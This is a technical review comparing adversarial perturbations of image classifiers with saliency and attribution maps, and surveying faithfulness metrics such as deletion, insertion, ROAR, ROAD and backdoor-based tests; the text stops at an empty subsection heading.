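# Adversarial perturbations compared with saliency and attribution methods as explanations of image classifiers

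## Adversarial perturbations, gradients and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Such a network has millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it classified a particular photograph as a gazelle. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain single decisions. Most of these methods produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the decision. A smaller group, the subject here, searches for a slight change to the picture that alters the decision, and treats that change as the explanation. Both kinds of explanation can be judged by whether they reflect what the classifier's output depends on (their faithfulness) and whether they help the people who look at them.

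### What the network returns and what a map adds

A colour image enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. VGG-16, which many of the experiments below use, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive as long as the prediction stands and reaches zero where the prediction is about to change.

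An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel or region mattered to the output. The classifier alone does not determine these scores, so every attribution method has to add assumptions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as pixels and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many maps fit.

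*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains gradient saliency by starting from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to move the score a lot, which is part of the idea behind adversarial perturbations.

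Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took one image, moved it by an amount no person could see, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives swung sharply although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, and averages over many noisy copies:

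$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here M_c is the gradient map for class c. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave better-looking maps, judged by eye because there was no true map to compare with. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the result. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later found that the procedure adds some noise of its own, because many of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and put the share of this noise as high as 12.62 percent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, which is a slightly different function from the one in use.

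### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Smoothing does not help where the score has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At a pixel value of 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency assigns the pixel nothing, although it is the only input the function has. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this by choosing a reference image x′ that stands for missing information, usually a black one, and summing the gradients met on the straight line from x′ to the input x:

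$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here g_i(t) is the derivative of the network's output F with respect to pixel i, at the image that lies a fraction t of the way from x′ to x. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. In the one-pixel example, the line from x′ to x crosses the part where F rises, and IG gives the pixel a score of 1. This score equals F(x) − F(x′) because IG satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all pixels add up to that difference.

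Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey show this with a function that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each input receives one half, while with (1, 0) the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are valid because they are comparisons with different references. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces those claims with four sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of attribution methods. Under all four, the user still has to choose the reference image.

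Because the formula multiplies by the difference between pixel and reference, a black pixel always scores zero when the reference is black. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for any map multiplied by the input. Such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network correctly recognises the ball.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these derivatives into one weight for that map. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The output is a smooth blob over a region and is not meant to divide the score among pixels.

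### Covering parts of the image

Some attribution methods don't use gradients and instead measure how the classifier's score changes when parts of the image are hidden. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by occluding portions of the input. In the usual form, known as Occlusion, a grey or black patch slides over the image, and each position receives the drop in score that the patch causes there. LIME switches segments of the image on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses; the fitted weights are the explanation. RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class score of the masked image.

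Occlusion, LIME and RISE all alter the image, and the literature often calls them perturbation methods. In all three, the researcher decides in advance what the change will be. The patch is grey whatever the network computes, and the masks are random. An adversarial perturbation comes from a search against the classifier, which determines where to change the image, in what direction and by how much. Some methods combine a search with a change chosen in advance. Meaningful Perturbation, for example, searches for the best place to blur or blank out, but the blur itself is fixed beforehand. In the rest of this report, "comparison methods" are established methods against which researchers test new ones, and they include Occlusion, LIME, RISE, the gradient-based maps and Grad-CAM.

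### Finding an adversarial perturbation

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the search as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign the image x + r to a chosen other class, while every pixel stays within its valid range. Two measures of size are common. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so changing every pixel by one shade gives the same norm as changing only one pixel by one shade.

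The perturbations can be tiny. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximated the smallest l2 perturbation by treating the network as linear, moving to the boundary of that linear model, and repeating from the new point until the class changed. On GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the average perturbation's l2 norm was 0.19 percent of the image's.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation. The method moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On the same network, it needed a perturbation of 4.7 percent, about 25 times as large. The perturbation a user sees therefore depends heavily on the attack, which matters more when the perturbation serves as an explanation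 than when the goal is only to fool the classifier.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a small step size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as follows.

1. Fix a budget ε, the most that any pixel may change, and start at a random point within it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, the penalty that training tries to lower, with respect to every pixel.
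3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that the single-step method turned out to underestimate how vulnerable networks are. However, PGD maximises the loss within a fixed budget and does not look for the smallest change. Finding the smallest change requires rerunning the attack with lower budgets until it fails.

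Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The final losses were close together, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the allowed range, at angles near 90 degrees. This is reassuring for security testing, because one run is nearly as damaging as any other. But a map drawn from one perturbation is incomplete as an explanation, since it shows only one of many quite different changes that overturn the decision about equally well.

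### Where the two families meet

On a linear classifier an attack and a gradient map contain the same information. If the margin is f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest l2 perturbation that brings it to zero is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

which points straight down the gradient w. A small example shows how far this agreement reaches. Take an "image" of three pixels a, b and c with values 0, 2 and 5, where 0 is black, and a margin of 3a + b + 0c. The margin is 2.

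| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient of the margin | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest l2 perturbation | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest l-infinity perturbation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| IG, black reference image | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion with black | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The l2 perturbation brings the margin to exactly zero (3 × −0.6 plus 1.8), and a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the decision. It ranks a first, as gradient saliency does. The l-infinity perturbation moves a and b by the same 0.5, because under that norm there is no benefit in changing any pixel that has an effect by less than the maximum. It still separates pixels that matter from pixels that do not, but it does not rank the ones that matter. A map of the size of an l-infinity perturbation can therefore be nearly flat over most of the image even when the network relies on a few pixels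 far more than on the rest.

IG assigns the whole score to b. Pixel a has the largest weight but scores zero because it is black in both the image and the reference. Against a reference image with all pixels at 5, IG would score a at −15 and b at −3, so a would again have the largest score in absolute value. The IG scores describe what the pixels contributed to the sum compared with the reference, while the perturbation describes what would have to change.

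In the example, pixel a is already black, but the l2 perturbation pushes it to −0.6, a value no image can have. Under the pixel range limit from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the only way to reduce the margin is to darken b by the full 2, and the perturbation then ranks the pixels as IG does. What an attack appears to explain can therefore depend on whether it respects the pixel range.

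Gradient saliency normally uses the score of one class, while an attack has to close the gap between that score and a rival class's score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that with several classes, the smallest perturbation follows the difference between two classes' weights. A saliency map for "dog" will highlight a pixel that raises the "dog" and "wolf" scores equally, but changing that pixel won't help an attack change the prediction from "dog" to "wolf".

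The other complication is curvature. Most modern networks are piecewise linear, and Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, note that the smallest l2 perturbation equals the gradient direction, up to scale, if the image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece. Often they lie on different pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces between images and their gradient-sign adversarial versions and found many boundaries, significantly more than in random directions. Mądry and colleagues also saw the correlation between perturbation and gradient weaken as the perturbation budget grew, and found some perturbations that pointed against the gradient. An attack on a deep network therefore captures information that a single gradient misses, but experiments are needed to determine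 whether this information makes for a better explanation.

### Why the perturbation looks like noise

Explanations that give the smallest change needed for a different outcome are easy to read and popular outside computer vision. Philosophers call them counterfactual explanations. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. An adversarial perturbation makes this kind of change to an image, and Elliott and colleagues regard it as a counterfactual explanation under another name. On ordinary networks, the smallest edit that stops the network from classifying an image as a bird alters pixels all over the picture, not just those of the bird, in a pattern that resembles static. Wang and colleagues describe counterfactual explanation as a search for changes that are both minimal and meaningful, whereas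 an unrestricted attack only requires them to be minimal.

One proposed cause is the large number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if each of n inputs moves by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, a linear score shifts by εmn. With the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, weights of average size 0.01 and a change of one shade in 255, the score shifts by almost 6, though no pixel has visibly changed. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the condition more generally, saying that a small perturbation is enough whenever the classifier's output is small compared with the length of its weight vector.

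Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a purely linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on normal digits and 99 percent after the attack. The perturbation is the sign of each weight, so it is as faithful to the model as an l-infinity perturbation can be, but they reported that a human observer could not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. So even in a one-layer model, a perturbation can be faithful without being useful to people.

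The other possible cause of adversarial vulnerability is network depth. A network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, and in some directions each layer slightly enlarges a change. These enlargements compound, so a factor of 1.2 per layer becomes about 32 over 19 layers. Elliott and colleagues call this exploding gradients, after a long-known problem in training deep networks. They use it to explain attacks that succeed by changing a few pixels, or even one, which the sum of many tiny changes cannot explain. Gradients also become erratic with depth. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of a weightlifter and found that the gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the prediction did. They attribute adversarial examples to the combination of gradient noise and high dimension.

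Adversarial directions cross unusually many linear pieces, which counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' stronger claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. It doesn't count against their argument that many small changes add up, which requires only a large number of inputs. Elliott and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of a perturbation's growth through the layers, by penalising perturbations that greatly disturb the network's intermediate layers. With this penalty, the perturbations were concentrated on the object but were still too faint to see. Elliott and colleagues concluded that both explanations are partly right, because blocking the growth changes where a perturbation falls, while the number of pixels still keeps it invisible.

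## How attribution maps are scored for faithfulness

An attribution map and an adversarial perturbation can rank the same pixels differently, and there is no ground truth to show which ranking is right. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the network would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They remove a map's highest-ranked pixels and record the class score, compare the map with objects people have outlined, or check that the map changes when the network's weights do.

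### Deletion, insertion and mu-Fidelity

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion scores along with the random-mask method of that name. To compute the deletion score, they start from the original image and turn its pixels black a few at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step they record the probability that the network gives the predicted class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low area is good, because the probability should collapse early if the map has found what the network relied on. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. With N pixels and a class probability s,

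$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s\big(x^{(-k)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s\big(x^{(+k)}\big)$$

where x^(−k) is the image without its k highest-ranked pixels, and x^(+k) is the blurred copy with those k pixels restored. Some studies stop early, in one case after 3.6 percent of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). Scores from different papers are often not comparable for this reason.

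Insertion starts from a blurred canvas to avoid sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if pixels are added to a plain canvas and form an oval patch, the network may recognise a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good network can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. On ResNet-50, another common network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

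Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Mu-Fidelity also uses the sizes of the attribution scores. It takes many random sets S of pixels, all with the same number of pixels, and replaces each set with the reference image x′. It then correlates the drop in the class score with the sum of the map's scores φ over the set:

$$\mu F = \mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s\big(x_{S \to x'}\big)\Big)$$

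A value of 1 means that the map perfectly predicts the relative sizes of the drops. All three scores fix the replacement value in advance. Robustness-S_r, which a later section covers, instead measures the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation confined to the pixels that the map marks as relevant.

### Human labels and random weights

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel of a map falls inside the box that people drew around the object, and accuracy is the share of hits. With VGG-16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE reached 87.3 percent and the best of the other methods reached 80.0 percent. Weak localisation draws a box around all pixels above some threshold and checks whether it overlaps enough with the human-drawn box, usually by at least half of their combined area.

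Both tests measure whether a map matches human judgments of where the object is. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network may classify a picture as a car partly because of the road, and a map that correctly highlights the road then loses points. Conversely, a map that always marked the most prominent object would score well whatever the network computed. High pointing accuracy is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to believe that the network relies on the object.

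The weight-randomisation sanity check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the attribution map. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. The check catches methods that act mainly as edge detectors. Passing it doesn't establish that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

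### The same orders under two reference values

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how much a deletion score depends on the reference image. The pixels a, b and c have values 0, 2 and 5, and the margin is 3a + b + 0c. The l2 perturbation ranks them a, b, c. IG with a black reference ranks b first and gives both a and c a score of zero. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and the table puts a before c. The areas are those under curves that plot the margin instead of a probability, with straight lines between the points.

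| Removed pixels become | Order of removal | Margin after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | a, b, c (perturbation) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Black (0) | b, a, c (IG) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Bright (5) | a, b, c (perturbation) | 2, 17, 20, 20 | 48 |
| Bright (5) | b, a, c (IG) | 2, 5, 20, 20 | 36 |
| Bright (5) | c, b, a | 2, 2, 5, 20 | 18 |

With black as the replacement, IG's order scores better, 1 to 3. The perturbation's order replaces a first, which changes nothing because a is already black. On a linear classifier, however, IG's score for a pixel is exactly the drop in the margin when that pixel takes its reference value, so no order can beat IG's when the deletion test uses the same reference. IG's better score therefore follows from the shared reference and is not independent evidence that b matters more than a.

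With a replacement value of 5, replacing a or b raises the margin, so a low area no longer indicates a faithful map. The order with the lowest area is now c, b, a, even though changing c has no effect. IG's order still has a lower area than the perturbation's, but only because b raises the margin less than a does. A test that rewarded the order that moved the margin fastest would favor the perturbation's order, because changing a moves the margin by 15 and changing b moves it by 3. Mu-Fidelity also depends on the replacement value. With sets of one pixel, the IG map correlates perfectly with the drops when pixels are replaced with black, but the correlation is only 0.33 when they are replaced with 5.

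There are many more ways to remove a pixel from a real image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that black, blurred, average-coloured and inpainted images each represent a missing pixel differently, and that a pixel's contribution can change with the representation used. Averaging a score over several of these reference images makes it less dependent on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which references to include.

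### Images unlike those in training

Deletion also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such images.

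In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted the top 10 percent of pixels, as ranked by each of ten explanation methods, from CIFAR-10 images. A detector for images outside the training distribution flagged 64.24 percent of the results, compared with 10.15 percent of the untouched images. When they copied the top pixels onto a black canvas, as in a single step of an insertion test, the detector flagged 99.99 percent. Deleting a random 10 percent of pixels lowered the class probability more than deleting the top pixels chosen by most of the explanation methods. They call this result random dominance. It appeared on CIFAR-10 and the more varied Tiny ImageNet, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST, IG and Occlusion clearly outperformed random deletion.

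Random dominance is less surprising if deletion works partly as an attack. Black specks scattered over a photograph are high-contrast noise, and they can disrupt the network's early layers whether or not they cover anything important. Petsiuk and colleagues made RISE's masks coarse and smooth because switching pixels on and off independently may cause what they call adversarial effects. Their deletion score has no such protection, since it blackens pixels in whatever pattern the map has. A map can therefore get an excellent deletion score by marking the places where the network is easiest to disrupt, without showing what the network used in the intact photograph. This is a serious problem when comparing attribution maps with adversarial perturbations, because attacks work by finding such places.

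Deletion can reasonably be defended because it measures an actual effect on the network, without relying on anyone's opinion about where the object is. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both prefer it to insertion because it starts from the real image. The first steps affect the area under the curve most, and in deletion these steps use images close to the original. Insertion starts from a canvas that resembles no photograph. The detector results of He and colleagues support this preference, but they also show that most of the tiny CIFAR-10 images were already out of distribution with a tenth of the pixels removed.

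Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* varied the coarseness of one method's maps on 1,000 ImageNet images, and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. On a separate set of 2,000 images, *Look at the Variance!* compared insertion scores with those of a random pixel order. Occlusion scored below random on three of four networks, while RISE, whose maps are smooth, scored far above it on all four. Without the random control, a reader could easily mistake Occlusion's scores for modest evidence in its favour.

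### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the distribution problem. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. If a map ranks the informative pixels highest, the new network should have low accuracy. They tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

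Gradient saliency and IG did worse than a random order at every level of removal. They were also no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges and doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it clearly beat the random order. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with a test on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all the uninformative inputs, 75 percent of the total.

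ROAR scores a map by how well a new network can learn from the pixels left after the map's highest-scored ones are removed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph largely repeat each other, so removing scattered pixels takes away little that the new network can't recover, while removing a compact blob takes away the whole object. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed in the order IG ranked them. Grad-CAM did much better, and smoothing another method's maps was enough to match Grad-CAM's result.

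*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) turns this into a general objection. Blurring a finished map without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network's decision. Yet in the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of house numbers and birds, such processing often improved the ROAR result. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the network. IG's poor result may be due as much to the speckled texture of its maps as to any lack of faithfulness.

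Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape and position of the removed area can also give away the answer to a retrained network. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map covers the object, so the network can tell the side from where the image is blanked out. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the outline of the removed area, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images.

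Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed area hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, which is almost no agreement. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or higher. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

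The new filling completely changed some rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, IG combined with SmoothGrad ranked last of four IG variants with fixed-colour filling and first with the new filling. ROAD reduces the leak through the outline, but Song and colleagues found that it, too, is biased towards blurry maps.

### Planting a known cause

He and colleagues avoided deletion altogether by creating networks for which they knew part of the answer. They trained image classifiers to output a chosen class whenever a small white square appeared in the lower right corner, a manipulation known as a backdoor. An explanation for such an image ought to highlight the square. They then ran three trend-based tests:

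- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, they saved the network repeatedly while it was learning the backdoor. As the probability of the chosen class rose, the map's top pixels should have covered more of the square.
- In the partial-trigger test, they kept the backdoored network fixed and revealed the square gradually, from 10 to 100 percent.
- The evolving-model test used no backdoor. They followed ordinary training and checked whether the top pixels settled down as the loss did.

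Each test returns the correlation between the two trends. On CIFAR-10, IG averaged 0.62 over the three tests, and Occlusion and a squared, smoothed form of IG each averaged 0.71. These were the best results. IG also did well on Tiny ImageNet, although it had scored below random under ROAR.

Backdoor tests come closer than deletion tests to comparing a map with a known correct answer, and they keep the images within the range the network has learned to handle. But they cover an unusually easy case, because a fixed square in a fixed corner is much simpler than the features that distinguish one breed of dog from another. White pixels also favor IG when its reference is black, because they are as far from black as possible. The evolving-model test doesn't need a planted shortcut, but a map can stabilize as the loss does and still highlight the wrong things.

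### How often the scores disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores in a benchmark called LATEC, which covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. The image tests use three datasets and three networks, including a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Integrated Gradients ranked 5th of the 17 methods on insertion but 14th on deletion, and 4th on mu-Fidelity (listed in LATEC as Faithfulness Correlation) but 12th on ROAD.

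Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics meant to measure the same quality agree more than random rankings would. For Occlusion and three other methods, they found significant agreement in only about 27 percent of cases. The metrics mostly agreed for Expected Gradients, which averages IG over many reference images and ranked first on insertion and fourth on deletion. Klein and colleagues saw no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found one for VarGrad.

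More recent experiments on ImageNet give results for IG that differ from the earlier ones. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) scored IG on two convolutional networks, replacing pixels with black. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) scored it on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and averaged over black, grey and blurred references.

| Network | IG, deletion (lower is better) | Grad-CAM, deletion | IG, insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, insertion |
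|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Zhang and McMillan) | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.453 |
| ResNet-50 (Zhang and McMillan) | 0.065 | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.563 |
| ViT-B/16 (Schinagl and colleagues) | 0.186 | 0.286 | 0.554 | 0.498 |

On the convolutional networks, IG had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of all the established methods that Zhang and McMillan tested, the opposite of its pattern in LATEC. On the transformer, it beat Grad-CAM on both scores. A linear classifier could not produce the split seen on the convolutional networks if both scores used the same reference, because insertion would add back exactly what deletion removes. Deep networks can produce it because they respond to combinations of pixels. A likely explanation is that IG's top pixels are scattered, so blackening them quickly ruins the picture, but restoring them to a black image shows nothing recognisable.

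Klein and colleagues recommend ranking methods on many metrics and reporting both the average rank and the spread. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a similar benchmark, Meta-Rank, which combines results from multiple settings. Using many metrics protects against a researcher picking the one that favours a new method, but less against errors that the metrics share, and most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics alter pixels and measure the change in the output. Klein and colleagues say that LATEC compares methods and doesn't establish how faithful any one of them is.

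### Maps optimised for the scores

Zhang and McMillan studied the effect of optimizing attribution maps for the insertion score alone. Their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five nested masks that keep between 10 and 90 percent of the image and maximize the class score, then averages the masks to produce the map. EQO reached insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, far above every other method, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

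To find out how the network arrived at these high scores, they looked at the feature maps, or channels, of its last convolutional block. For each intact image, they switched off channels one by one, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability fell below half its original value. Then they repeated the insertion test with the same channels off. If an attribution map shows the evidence that the network normally uses, its insertion score should drop sharply.

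The other methods' scores fell to between 36 and 46 percent of their original values, while EQO kept 79 percent of its score on VGG-16 and 82 percent on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the effect came from the particular channels. The masked images had led the network to the same class through other internal features, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. They also ran the optimisation with an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class, and still got the requested class for more than 92 percent of targets on every network they tested.

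On the convolutional networks, EQO's deletion scores on ImageNet were the worst in the comparison, which would have given some warning of the problem. On the small transformer DeiT-Small, however, EQO's deletion score of 0.184 was well within the range of the other methods, and a version of the channel test adapted to image patches couldn't distinguish it from two established methods. Only the all-black image and the changes in internal activations clearly showed the problem.

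The channel test has its own weaknesses, because switching off channels creates internal states that never occur in normal use, and the result depends on which layer the researcher chooses and when the switching stops. Zhang and McMillan have shown rerouting only for insertion with black, blurred and plain-coloured references, and they note that ROAD's filling might limit it. They partly prevented rerouting by blocking the updates that would push internal activations further from their values on the intact image. The insertion scores then dropped to 0.512 and 0.590, still higher than Grad-CAM's, and the maps again depended on the original channels about as much as other methods' maps did.

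Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network, AHA, to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores for a given classifier. Sorting pixels is a problem for gradient-based training, because a small change to the map either leaves the order unchanged or abruptly swaps two pixels. AHA therefore uses soft sorting, in which a region can partly occupy several ranks. On ViT-B/16 it scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, better than IG and Grad-CAM on both. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved these scores to 0.121 and 0.649.

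Schinagl and colleagues recognised that training on single pixels could exploit high-frequency artefacts in the classifier, so their method, AHA, ranks square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, shifts the grid at random, and penalises isolated peaks. They report gains on ROAD and on agreement with human outlines of objects, neither of which AHA was trained to improve. They still describe deletion and insertion as proxies that depend on the reference image. AHA's maps follow object boundaries closely, but this is weak evidence about the classifier, because AHA is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network with its own representation of objects. Training on regions makes pixel artefacts less likely, but it does not constrain which internal features of the classifier produce the score.

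## Maps read directly from an adversarial perturbation

The simplest way to turn an adversarial perturbation into an attribution map is to plot how much the attack changed each pixel. On an ordinary network the plot looks like noise, so researchers have to constrain the attack or process its output to make the map readable. Elliott and colleagues constrained the attack, and their method is the most thoroughly tested of this kind.

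### The loss and the map

Their search looks for the altered image x′ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \big\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2$$

M(x′) is the margin of the original class at the altered image, and T is a target below zero. With T = −2, the value used in most of the experiments, the first term reaches zero when a rival class leads the original class by 2. Because this term is squared, pushing the image further into the rival class does not reduce it. The last term is the squared l2 norm of the perturbation, which keeps the pixel changes small. The first and last terms together make an ordinary l2 attack.

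Elliott and colleagues added the middle term. C^(l) stands for the activations of layer l, so the term measures how far the altered image's activations are from the original's, summed over a chosen set of layers. This measure, known as perceptual loss, comes from work on restyling and enlarging images. Adding it has the same effect as confining the search to a ball around the original image, with distance measured in activations, hence the "perceptual ball" in the paper's title. In most experiments, this term had a weight λ′ of 10,000 and the pixel penalty had a weight λ of 1.

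To make the map, Elliott and colleagues average the squared change over a pixel's three colour channels and smooth the result with a Gaussian blur of width σ. Because of the squaring, a pixel that changed three times as much as another scores nine times as high before the blur. Squaring also discards the sign, so the map can't show whether the attack lightened or darkened a region. The perturbation stays invisible even with the penalty, so a user sees a heat map much like Grad-CAM's but can't see the counterfactual that produced it.

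### What the internal penalty does

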